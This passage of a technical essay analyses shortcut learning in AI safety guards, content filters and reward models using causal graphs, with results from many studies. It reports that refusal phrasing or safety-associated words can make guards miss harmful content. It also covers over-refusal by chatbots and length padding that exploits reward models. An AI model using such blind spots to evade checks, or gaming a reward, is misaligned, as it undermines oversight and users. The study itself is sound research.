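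Missing annotator identities can hide a causal path. Suppose strict annotators flag 20% of harmless posts and lenient ones flag 5%, whatever the dialect. If the strict annotators receive 80% of the AAE posts and 20% of the others, 17% of harmless AAE posts and 8% of other harmless posts will be labelled toxic. Without a record of who labelled each post, a developer could mistake this gap for a reaction to AAE, even though each annotator treats the dialects alike.

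Conditioning on the text is also hard. Dialect and label should be independent among posts with the same text and annotator, but almost every post appears only once, so there are too few matching posts to test this.

### Randomised and repeated labelling

Assigning posts to annotators at random removes any arrow from dialect to annotator. In the example above, half of each dialect's posts would go to strict annotators, and annotators would flag 12.5% of the harmless posts in each dialect. Any remaining gap between the dialects would have to come from the posts, either because they differ in true harm or because annotators misread one dialect.

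A developer can separate these two explanations by also randomising the wording. Each annotator sees either the original post or a faithful rewrite in the other dialect. The writer's intention is the same in both, so a difference in labels shows the effect of dialect. Törnberg's experiment applied the same logic with language models as annotators.

Repeated labelling, like voting among models, reduces random mistakes but not shared misreadings. If each of five annotators wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in African American English, the majority wrongly flags only about 6% when they err independently, but still 20% when they all misread the same posts. How often annotators agree shows which case is closer to the truth.

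Five annotators who share a misreading agree with each other as well as five who are right, so repeated labels from the same kind of annotator can't establish whether a text is truly harmful. Fluent speakers of each dialect could label a random sample of its texts, and their labels could be used to estimate how often the other annotators are wrong. This would be cheaper than relabelling everything.

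### Refusals in the training data of guard models

The best example of a forecast from training data involves guard models that judge a chatbot's responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two training datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, before testing guards trained on them.

Building such a dataset requires both harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts. Developers often get the harmless ones from safety-trained ("aligned") language models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. A simple graph of this process is:

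```
source model → refusal language
source model → harmful content → label
```

The source model is a common cause of refusal language and harmful content, so refusal language predicts the label even if the labeler looks only at the content. One could add an arrow from refusal language to harmful content, because a model that starts to refuse usually doesn't go on to help. With or without this arrow, adding refusal language to a response without changing its harmful content shouldn't change the label.

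The audit counted how often refusal and harm occur together in responses to harmful prompts.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

None of the 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix is labelled harmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 (0.6%) in GR-Train are. A guard that labelled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would agree with 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. It would need to read the content to do better on the responses that comply, but reading wouldn't improve its accuracy on refusals in WildGuardMix, where it would already match every label.

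WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals and GR-Train has almost none, which is a failure of positivity. The rules "harmful content makes a response harmful" and "a refusal is always harmless" therefore fit WildGuardMix's refusals equally well. A developer could have forecast from the counts that some guards would learn the second rule and miss harmful responses that contain refusal language.

The test supported this forecast. Guards trained on these two datasets relied on refusal language far more than guards trained on Aegis2, which has a broader range of safe responses.

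The comparison involved three guards trained on the audited datasets and two trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. It doesn't prove that the difference in data was responsible, because the guards also differ in size and underlying model, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain one model on different versions of the data. They also tested guards whose developers haven't disclosed the training data, and outsiders can't carry out the first three steps of the procedure for those guards.

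It is also not obvious why Aegis2 should help. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger, offer other help or change the subject. Adding 5,200 safe responses without refusal language to WildGuardMix would reduce the accuracy of the refusal rule from 89% to 72%, but the data would still contain no refusals labelled harmful. Feng and colleagues give no matching counts for Aegis2, so it is hard to say which feature of the data mattered.

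The zero in the table could also come from label bias. Some refusals may have contained harmful content that the labelling process missed because of the refusal, in which case the graph needs an arrow from refusal language to the label. Both graphs fit the counts and lead to the same forecast, but they call for different remedies. The developer needs new examples if no refusals contained harmful content, but needs to correct the labels if some did.

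Reading a random sample of refusals would help settle the question. If reviewers found no harmful content in 300 of them, the share of all refusals with harmful content would very probably be below 1%, which could still leave up to about 100 mislabelled refusals in WildGuardMix.

The graph also predicts a wider range of shortcuts than the counts do. If aligned and unaligned models differ in tone, length or formatting, those differences will predict the label too, so developers should test whether the classifier relies on them as well as on refusal language.

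### Question words and commands

WildGuardMix also contains prompts, and these have a different problem. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in the training data by how closely they go with each label y. Their measure is local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)].

The first factor is larger for common words, and the second is larger for words that predict the label well. Suppose half of the data is safe. A word that accounts for 2% of the data and is safe in 90% of its uses scores about 0.011. A word that accounts for 0.1% and is always safe scores 0.0007. This weighting toward common words makes the measure reasonable for forecasting, because the classifiers in the previous section used common cues more reliably than rare ones.

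The five items most strongly associated with the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can", because safe prompts were often questions. Harmful prompts were often commands that began with words like "Write" or "Create". These patterns probably come from how developers generate synthetic prompts, which would make them label-generated features.

To test the forecast, the researchers put random selections of the words associated with harm into meaningless lists. Two guard models, WildGuard and NemoGuard, generally flagged more lists as the number of these words increased. Random vocabulary had less effect. Words associated with safety made both guards miss more harmful prompts, and the effect was much larger for NemoGuard. The tests show that the words influence the guards, but it isn't clear how a guard should classify a meaningless list, which is very different from an ordinary prompt.

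The results for ordinary prompts are more mixed. In WildGuard's training data, 33% of the words in a typical safe prompt are associated with safety and 17% with harm. The table compares the safe prompts in four test sets with WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Test set | Safety words in safe prompts | Harm words in safe prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
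| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98% |
| WildGuardTest | 18% | 28% | 93% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 69% |
| ORBench | 15% | 30% | 40% |

WildGuard has the highest precision on XSTest, whose safe prompts are most like those in its training data. Tasawong and colleagues take this as evidence of a shortcut. But WildGuard's precision differs greatly between WildGuardTest and ORBench, which have similar shares of the words behind the proposed shortcut. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains, so it is a poor measure for comparing performance across test sets.

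The harmful prompts in XSTest provide a better check. Safety words appear in 36% of them and harm words in only 14%, so a filter that relied mainly on these words would miss most of the prompts. WildGuard caught 92%, so the words seem to influence its decisions but not determine them.

XSTest measures whether guards wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged only 4.8% of these prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an even lower rate for another guard trained on the same data. These guards may understand context better than older ones, but they could also be relying on question words, because XSTest's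 safe prompts contain many of the question words that mark a prompt as safe in WildGuardMix. Harmless commands would be a stricter test of the forecast that guards learn this shortcut.

Another way to test whether a classifier relies on keywords is to remove them. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal representation. Removing telling words lowered the probability that a probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information left would score about 0.5. The lower figure suggests that the edited prompts contained misleading cues, so the drop may exaggerate how much the probes depended on the removed words. The same work avoids this problem by also comparing harmful and harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary.

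Relying less on these words doesn't necessarily make a guard better. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the words' influence by scoring a shuffled version of each prompt, which keeps its vocabulary but destroys its meaning. They then subtracted part of that score from the original prompt's score. When they did this for words associated with harm, WildGuard's average precision rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 94% to 86%, because some of its correct decisions had also depended on those words.

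### Harmful and harmless texts from different sources

The graph for refusals applies more widely, because developers often take their harmful and harmless examples from different sources. Any feature that identifies an example's source then also predicts its label.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this with 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could get many labels right by recognising, for example, the format of an email archive. In ordinary tests, a probe ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when the test prompts came from a dataset the probe hadn't seen in training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

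Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because a new dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack. Datasets with a single label don't explain all of it either. In five datasets that contained both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was new to the probe.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when the probe was trained without one dataset. If the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2, it depends almost entirely on the omitted dataset. Across the models tested, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts by this measure. A developer could have known before training that an example's source predicted its label, but finding these features required training the probe many times.

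The same problem can make chatbots refuse harmless requests. Developers teach chatbots to refuse using data similar to that used to train separate safety filters. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harmful parts of harmful training queries. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally. The researchers expected a model trained to refuse the original queries to refuse the harmless versions too.

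The test used a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed. The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before training and 71% afterwards, even though the training data also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers. When the harmless versions were reworded to be progressively less like the originals, it refused 71%, 64% and 45% of them.

Next, they replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless queries built from the same material as the harmful ones. The model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems and from 57% to 21% on general user questions. The model also became somewhat less safe. On the worst of three tests, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 1% to 8%.

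Both versions used the same model and harmful queries, so the comparison is close to a controlled test of the graph. However, the two sets of harmless data differed in size and style as well as in how closely they matched the harmful queries. The much smaller set worked better, which is hard to explain unless the match mattered. The model trained on ordinary instructions was also an extreme case because it refused almost every mathematics problem, which few useful chatbots would do.

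Some unnecessary refusals occur because a model already treats harmless and toxic prompts as similar before safety training, not because a source is associated with a label. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the neural tangent kernel to measure this similarity between toxic prompts and harmless ones with alarming words. It was high before safety training and stayed high, so teaching a model to refuse toxic prompts also raised its refusal rate on the harmless ones to more than 20%.

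A graph of the safety-training data would not show this similarity, so a developer would have to measure it in the pretrained model, as with the availability of a cue. Lu and colleagues measured it on only 25 prompts of each kind, so a forecast for a particular topic would need more prompts.

The training objective matters as well. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that guards learn shortcuts because they only have to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and can ignore most of the text. They trained a guard to reconstruct the text under each label and choose the label that explains it better:

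score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

This guard was less likely than others to flag harmless prompts with alarming phrases. It was trained on WildGuardMix and an Aegis dataset. The other guards used different data and underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

Alarming words can also mislead agents. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that some models trained to resist attacks refused harmless technical text containing security terms.

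### Dialects in text-to-image filters

Forecasting a filter's shortcuts is harder when its developer hasn't described the training data. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audits filters that check prompts for image generators. For the audit, GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 prompts from Standard American English into five other dialects, which gave 23,080 new prompts. About half of the prompts asked for harmful images.

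The table shows results for three filters: NSFW-T (an open-source classifier), LatentGuard (which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts), and OpenAI's moderation service. The first row gives the share of prompts flagged, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless prompts | NSFW-T, harmful prompts | LatentGuard, harmful prompts | OpenAI, harmful prompts |
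|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.8 | +16.5 | +15.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | +4.5 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +2.4 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | +1.6 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts far more often in some dialects, while OpenAI's service missed harmful ones more often. OpenAI's service flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, so its false positive rate had almost no room to fall. Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher rates on harmful prompts as over-flagging. Those rates show that LatentGuard reacts to dialect, but they aren't errors in themselves, because flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

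The filters might be reacting only to unfamiliar text. To check this, the researchers added typos to the original prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, according to the image-and-text model CLIP. Typos hardly changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, so unfamiliarity can't explain its reaction to Chicano English. It explains more of the results for OpenAI's service, where typos produced a 2.8-point drop, compared with 4.6 points for Jamaican English. This control is imperfect because two texts that CLIP places at the same distance may not be equally unfamiliar to another model.

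The rewriting may also have changed the prompts' meaning. But when a different model translated them back into Standard American English, OpenAI's service made the same decision as it had on the originals 98.9% of the time. No native speakers checked the dialect versions, so some may be unnatural or stereotyped.

If annotators misread AAE, or if a keyword search brought in many AAE texts labelled harmful, a causal graph would predict that a filter flags both harmless and harmful AAE prompts more often, as NSFW-T did. The same reasoning doesn't explain why NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English. If a dialect is almost absent from the training data, the graph doesn't predict the direction of the errors. The filter may mistake an unfamiliar spelling for a similar-looking harmful word, or it may fail to recognise a harmful word in its dialect form. A developer would need to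 count how often each dialect's features appeared with each label. Kim and colleagues don't describe the filters' training data, so any graph could explain these results only after the fact.

They did run a controlled experiment on a new filter, training the same small language model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Standard American English prompts. When the training data contained no other dialects, the false positive rates for the five other dialects differed from the standard one by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap was 5.2 points when 0.5% of the prompts were in other dialects, and 0.1 points when 1% were. Detection of harmful prompts hardly depended on dialect in any version, so the experiment reproduced over-flagging but not the missed harm seen in OpenAI's service.

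One percent of this training data is only about 40 prompts, which is surprisingly few. One possible reason for the over-flagging is that the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. The harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky image requests, and the harmless ones from photo captions that a language model had expanded into lists of keywords such as "35mm lens" and "8k". A filter could learn to recognise these lists as harmless. Rewriting them in a dialect often turned them into looser sentences, which may have removed the cue and made them look harmful. A graph that included the source of the prompts would have predicted this over-flagging without any link between dialect and harm.

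Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by writing the harmful prompts as keyword lists too. Every dialect version kept the original prompt's label, so the experiment had no label bias.

### Forecasts and explanations

The table sorts these cases by what the researchers knew before they tested a model.

| Case | Known before the test | Forecast or explanation |
|---|---|---|
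| Refusal language in guards | Counts of refusals and harm labels | Forecast |
| Question words and commands | Words ranked from the training data | Forecast |
| Harmless parts of harmful queries | Queries taken from the training data | Forecast, followed by a change to the data |
| Source of the dataset | Many datasets had only one label | Forecast of the general cue, explanation of particular features |
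| Alarming words in harmless prompts | Nothing specific from the training data | Explanation |
| Dialect in existing image filters | Nothing about the filters' training data | Explanation |
| Dialect in the retrained image filter | The share of each dialect | Controlled test, based on an earlier finding |

The forecasts in the first three rows came from counts, word lists and edited queries rather than from causal graphs, and they predicted the direction of an effect but not its size. A paper can present a forecast before its results even if the researchers made the forecast afterwards, and readers can't know which other cues the researchers considered and dropped. A dated public record of the forecast would solve these problems.

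It would also help if studies reported which predicted shortcuts a classifier didn't learn. Tasawong and colleagues tested words in groups of up to 100, so their results don't show which individual words had no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava reported which of their listed cues each classifier ignored, so we can estimate how often a forecast from correlations is right.

### A controlled test

The strongest test would train the same model on datasets that differ in a single arrow. For the moderation graph, a developer could start with one large pool of posts and have both fluent AAE speakers and ordinary annotators label all of them. The developer could then draw training sets at random or by keyword search, which gives four versions:

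| | Labels from fluent speakers | Labels from ordinary annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Neither problem | Label bias |
| Keyword search | Selection | Both problems |

The four sets should be the same size and have the same share of posts labelled toxic. If label bias causes the filter to flag friendly AAE posts, both filters in the right-hand column should flag them. If the search causes the filter to flag talk of football, both filters in the bottom row should flag it, regardless of who labelled the posts. The developer would write down these predictions, then test all four filters on the same edited posts, labelled by fluent speakers.

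For refusal language, the developer could vary the share of refusals labelled harmful in the training data and keep everything else the same. This would show how many of these exceptions the data must include before a guard stops relying on the cue, which a comparison of finished guards can't show. It would also show whether Aegis2's method of adding other kinds of safe response works when the data still has no refusals labelled harmful.

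Each version needs many training runs. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with 0.5% dialect prompts, the average gap was 5.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8 across ten runs. With that much variation, a developer would need about 30 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a guard model with billions of parameters.

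The test could also prove the graph wrong. If a filter trained on a random sample with fluent speakers' labels still flagged friendly AAE posts, neither the annotators nor the search could fully explain this, and the developer would have to look for other causes, starting with the pretrained model.

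## What do causal graphs predict about reward models?

A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, so a causal graph of its data has to include the person who chooses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a graph for this kind of data. A simplified version is:

```
objective → prompt → responses → preference
objective → preference
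prompt    → preference
```

The objective is what the person wants from the chatbot, such as a detailed answer or a harmless one. It influences the prompt only if people write their own prompts.

### Texts as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow a framework from medical trials. The prompt x and the responses y and y′ are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. L(x; y, y′) is 1 if the person would choose y over y′ and 0 if not. Each person has a value of L for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but a dataset records only the values for the texts that person saw. The reward model has to predict the rest.

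Three assumptions make this possible in principle. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make between the recorded texts. It fails if a website cuts off long responses, because the annotator then judges a different text from the one in the dataset. Unconfoundedness means that the texts people see are unrelated to what they would prefer. It fails if doctors judge most of the medical answers and like technical language more than other people do. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. If a dataset never pairs a refusal with a helpful answer, it can't show which one people prefer.

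Under these assumptions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all people who would choose y if everybody saw these texts, and the right side is the share who chose y among the people who did see them.

Most texts in a preference dataset appear only once, so a reward model has to generalise from features that texts share. This requires two more assumptions. Latent sufficiency means that the features include everything about the texts that affects the reward. If people care about accuracy and tone, a model that represents only tone will fail. Latent positivity means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing, even though most possible texts never will. This assumption fails if complete answers are never short.

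Some of these features must describe the prompt. People want a summary to be more concise than a story, so no single rule about length works for both.

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, comparing scores across prompts can be misleading.

### Features that usually go together

To see what happens when latent positivity nearly fails, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores chatbot responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as

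r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following,

and labelled the response with the higher reward as the preferred one. The reward models saw the texts and the choices but not the scores. Each model trained on 15,000 pairs, and the researchers varied how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following.

They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted data where, in every pair, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The last row below gives the share of such conflicting pairs, calculated with their formula ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so these figures are approximate.

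| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, shifted data | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Conflicting pairs in training | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

Accuracy fell by almost 7 points on the shifted data but by less than 2 on similar data, so the problem would be hard to notice in an ordinary test.

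Only the conflicting pairs show how much weight each quality should get. If one response is both more truthful and better at following instructions, any positive weights lead to the same choice. Suppose instead that the first response is 2 points more truthful and the second is 1 point better at following instructions. The true rule scores the second response 0.25 higher, but a model that weighs the qualities equally scores the first 0.5 higher.

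Conflicting pairs are also harder in general. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on the shifted data. The gap grew to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9, so the correlation accounts for only about half of that larger gap. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so ordinary training on this dataset probably has the same problem.

Both qualities are legitimate reasons to prefer a response, so a causal graph that only separates real causes from irrelevant cues would miss this failure. A developer also needs to count how often the causes conflict.

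### When users write their own prompts

Many developers collect preferences from users who type a prompt and then choose between two responses. The user's objective is therefore a common cause of the prompt and the preference.

Suppose that 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer, and that experts write 90% of the prompts about specialist topics. Users will then choose the technical answer to these prompts 75% of the time. If the developer instead assigned the prompts at random to equal numbers of experts and others, they would choose it 55% of the time. A reward model trained on the users' own prompts would overestimate how much people in general like technical answers.

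Random assignment removes the arrow from objective to prompt, but the objective still affects the preference. A reward model that scores answers the same way for everyone would score the technical answer higher because 55% of people prefer it, even though 70% of the non-experts prefer the other answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this confounding with HH-RLHF, a preference dataset with two parts. In one part, people wrote requests for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the response labeled as preferred is the more harmless one. Other researchers had added synthetic labels that judge each part by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 examples in which the prompt type matched the objective 50% to 100% of the time.

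The three reward models in the comparison were all built on the same fixed representations from Llama 3. Each was given the objective but not the prompt type.

- The base model receives the objective as an additional input.
- The multihead model first computes a shared representation of the text, then uses a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training rewards the rest of the model for making this guess fail.

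The adversarial model minimises the preference loss minus λ times the guessing network's loss, with λ = 1. The objective is meant to be a proxy for the prompt type, so a representation that hides the objective should also discard the prompt type, but keep whatever helps to predict preferences.

The table shows accuracy on new examples whose prompt type doesn't match the objective.

| Training examples that match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
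|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training example matched, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched examples and between 64% and 68% on matched ones. The theory predicts this gap because no training example showed how a person who wants helpful answers judges responses to a harmful prompt, so the data can't distinguish the effect of the objective from that of the prompt type.

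The adversarial model's advantage over the multihead model was largest, at about 2.7 points, when 80% or 90% of the examples matched. When all of them matched, the adversarial model was the worst of the three. Hiding the prompt type can help a model learn from a few exceptions, but only if the training data includes them.

Adding mismatched training examples had a larger effect than changing the model. When their share rose from 0% to 10%, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, the multihead model 2.5 and the base model 1.0, so the benefit depended on the model's design.

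Hiding the prompt type could reduce accuracy, because the best response often depends on the kind of prompt. Accuracy on matched examples didn't fall in this experiment, but it might for tasks that differ more. The experiment also gave the models each person's objective, which developers rarely know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for their reasons or inferring their objectives from other information about them.

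### How longer answers come to be preferred

Length is the best-known suspected shortcut in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in three datasets. They measured how often the preferred response was the longer one, then trained reward models and correlated their scores with length among responses to the same prompt. They also trained models on balanced data, in which longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often.

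| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Longer response preferred | Correlation with reward | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Instructions to write better or worse responses | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Annotators chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model had low confidence on most training pairs. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. This fits the research on availability, since length is easy to detect.

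Noise in the annotators' choices may also contribute. Suppose people choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time and nothing else about the answers affects their choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward model would always score the longer answer about 0.23 higher. Its scores would follow length far more consistently than the annotators' choices do, even though it had matched their average behaviour exactly.

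Reinforcement learning can exploit such a small difference. After a language model was trained on the WebGPT reward model's scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the increase in reward came from higher scores for answers of the same length.

In RLCD, the label comes before the text, because a language model receives an instruction to write a better or worse response. Length is therefore a label-generated feature, and other features produced by the same instruction may correlate with it. This could explain why balancing by length barely reduced the correlation in RLCD. Balancing removed the correlation in the other two datasets but lowered the accuracy of all three reward models by 7 to 9 points. Part of that loss could come from having fewer training pairs.

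### Is length spurious or a partial cause of quality?

The answer depends on which arrows connect length to the preference. A simple graph has two paths:

```
detail → usefulness → preference
detail → length     → preference
```

Detail can make an answer both more useful and longer, which would correlate length with preference even if annotators ignored length. In the causal graph, the arrow from length to preference represents label bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better ones.

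The graph has no arrow from length to usefulness, so length is a sign of usefulness, not a cause of it. The correlation in the data would look similar with or without label bias, but lengthening responses without adding detail can distinguish the two cases.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether GPT-4 as a judge prefers longer answers for their length or for the information they contain. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated material also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. GPT-4's preferences therefore seemed to depend on information rather than length itself. But repetition is an obvious fault and could have outweighed a mild preference for length. The experiment also doesn't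 show how human annotators would choose.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that length can itself matter when the user asks for it. If the user asked for a 1,000-word story, a story of 1,000 words is a better response than one of 200. The graph should therefore show the prompt and the length jointly influencing the quality of the response. Liu and colleagues' *RRM* instead treats response features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, as spurious, and builds its augmentation method on that assumption.

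Treating all effects of length as spurious can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which two methods of removing length bias each more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The paper also argues that length penalties can shift a bias to other features.

A reasonable standard is that a reward model's score shouldn't change with length when the content and the user's request stay the same. We can't tell from the correlations that Singhal and colleagues measured whether a model meets this standard, because longer answers usually contain more detail.

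Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate the effect of length by having GPT-4o rewrite responses. A single rewrite isn't enough because GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as correcting typos. They therefore rewrite each response twice. For a short response, the effect is

reward(lengthened) − reward(lengthened, then shortened again).

In the double rewrite, both versions of a text have been through GPT-4o, so corrections that appear in both cancel out. To check this, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. With a single rewrite, beginning with a vowel wrongly appeared to lower the reward, while the double rewrite gave an effect near zero.

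For several leading reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Much of the apparent length bias may therefore come from features that accompany length. The method assumes that lengthening and shortening a response introduce similar unwanted changes, which may not hold if GPT-4o adds information when it lengthens a response.

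Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of 171 words, and then with a wordier correct answer of 477 words. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordier, but several newer ones chose it less often. The developers of these newer models had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

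A developer therefore can't rely on older datasets to predict whether a reward model will learn to favor longer or shorter answers. They have to count how often longer answers win in the new training data, ideally among pairs where both answers are equally correct.

### African American English in reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. After removing examples with code, they had 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used rule-based programs to translate each prompt and both responses into AAE.

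Every model was less accurate on the AAE versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and 12 of the 17 falls were statistically significant. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but it preferred the response "1234" when the texts were in AAE.

The researchers then compared scores for texts with the same meaning in AAE and mainstream English. Besides the translated responses, they used 2,365 human-written pairs, most of which matched an AAE tweet with a person's rewrite in mainstream English. In another test, they changed only the dialect of the response to a fixed AAE prompt. The table shows how many models gave significantly higher scores to each dialect.

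| Texts compared | Mainstream English | AAE | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated responses | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Machine-translated responses to an AAE prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |

If the models penalized AAE itself, they should have scored it lower in the human-written pairs too. The quality of the translations may explain the difference. The programs changed "respect" to "respeck", "diversity" to "divusity" and "could" to "coot". In an earlier evaluation, AAE-speaking linguistics students gave such translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

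Odd spelling can strongly affect a reward model's scores. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, correcting the typos in a film review raised its reward from −7.6 to −5.6. The double rewrite wouldn't remove this effect from a dialect comparison, because the odd spellings appear only in the AAE versions. A better control would be mainstream English with equally unusual spelling, like the typos in Kim and colleagues' audit of image filters.

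The two sets of pairs also differ in the direction of translation, which was from mainstream English into AAE in the first and usually the reverse in the second. If translation makes a text less natural, that would count against AAE in the first set and against mainstream English in the second.

The human-written pairs have problems too. They are mostly tweets without prompts, so the researchers gave the models an empty prompt, which is unlike anything in ordinary preference data. The scoring method may also matter. The three models that favoured AAE most strongly score a text by how much preference training changed its probability, whereas most of the others output a score directly.

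These results show that reward models handle machine-translated AAE badly, but not that they generally score mainstream English higher than AAE written by people. Testing that would require fluent speakers to write responses to realistic prompts in both dialects.

A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), doesn't settle the question. It used ten reward models to score the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in mainstream English or AAE. On average, scores were slightly higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for AAE on logic and planning problems. But only the prompts differed, and preference data don't determine how scores compare across prompts, so these differences needn't affect which response a model prefers.

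### Label bias or missing positivity?

Label bias and a lack of AAE in the training data could each cause errors, but they predict different ones. If annotators mark AAE responses down, a reward model could learn to subtract a penalty c from every response in the dialect. With both responses in AAE, the penalty cancels out:

(q₁ − c) − (q₂ − c) = q₁ − q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the scores the responses would otherwise have received. The model's choice, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same.

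Both responses were in AAE when Mire and colleagues measured accuracy, so a constant penalty can't explain the average fall of 4 points. The penalty could vary, for example if one response has more AAE features than the other, and translation errors could also have changed some answers. But we would expect this fall from models that have seen too little AAE to judge its content reliably.

| Test | If annotators mark AAE down | If the data contain little AAE |
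|---|---|---|
| A better and a worse response, both in AAE | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
| The same content in both dialects | Mainstream English scores higher | The direction can vary between models |
| More AAE pairs, labelled by the same annotators | The penalty remains or grows | Accuracy improves |

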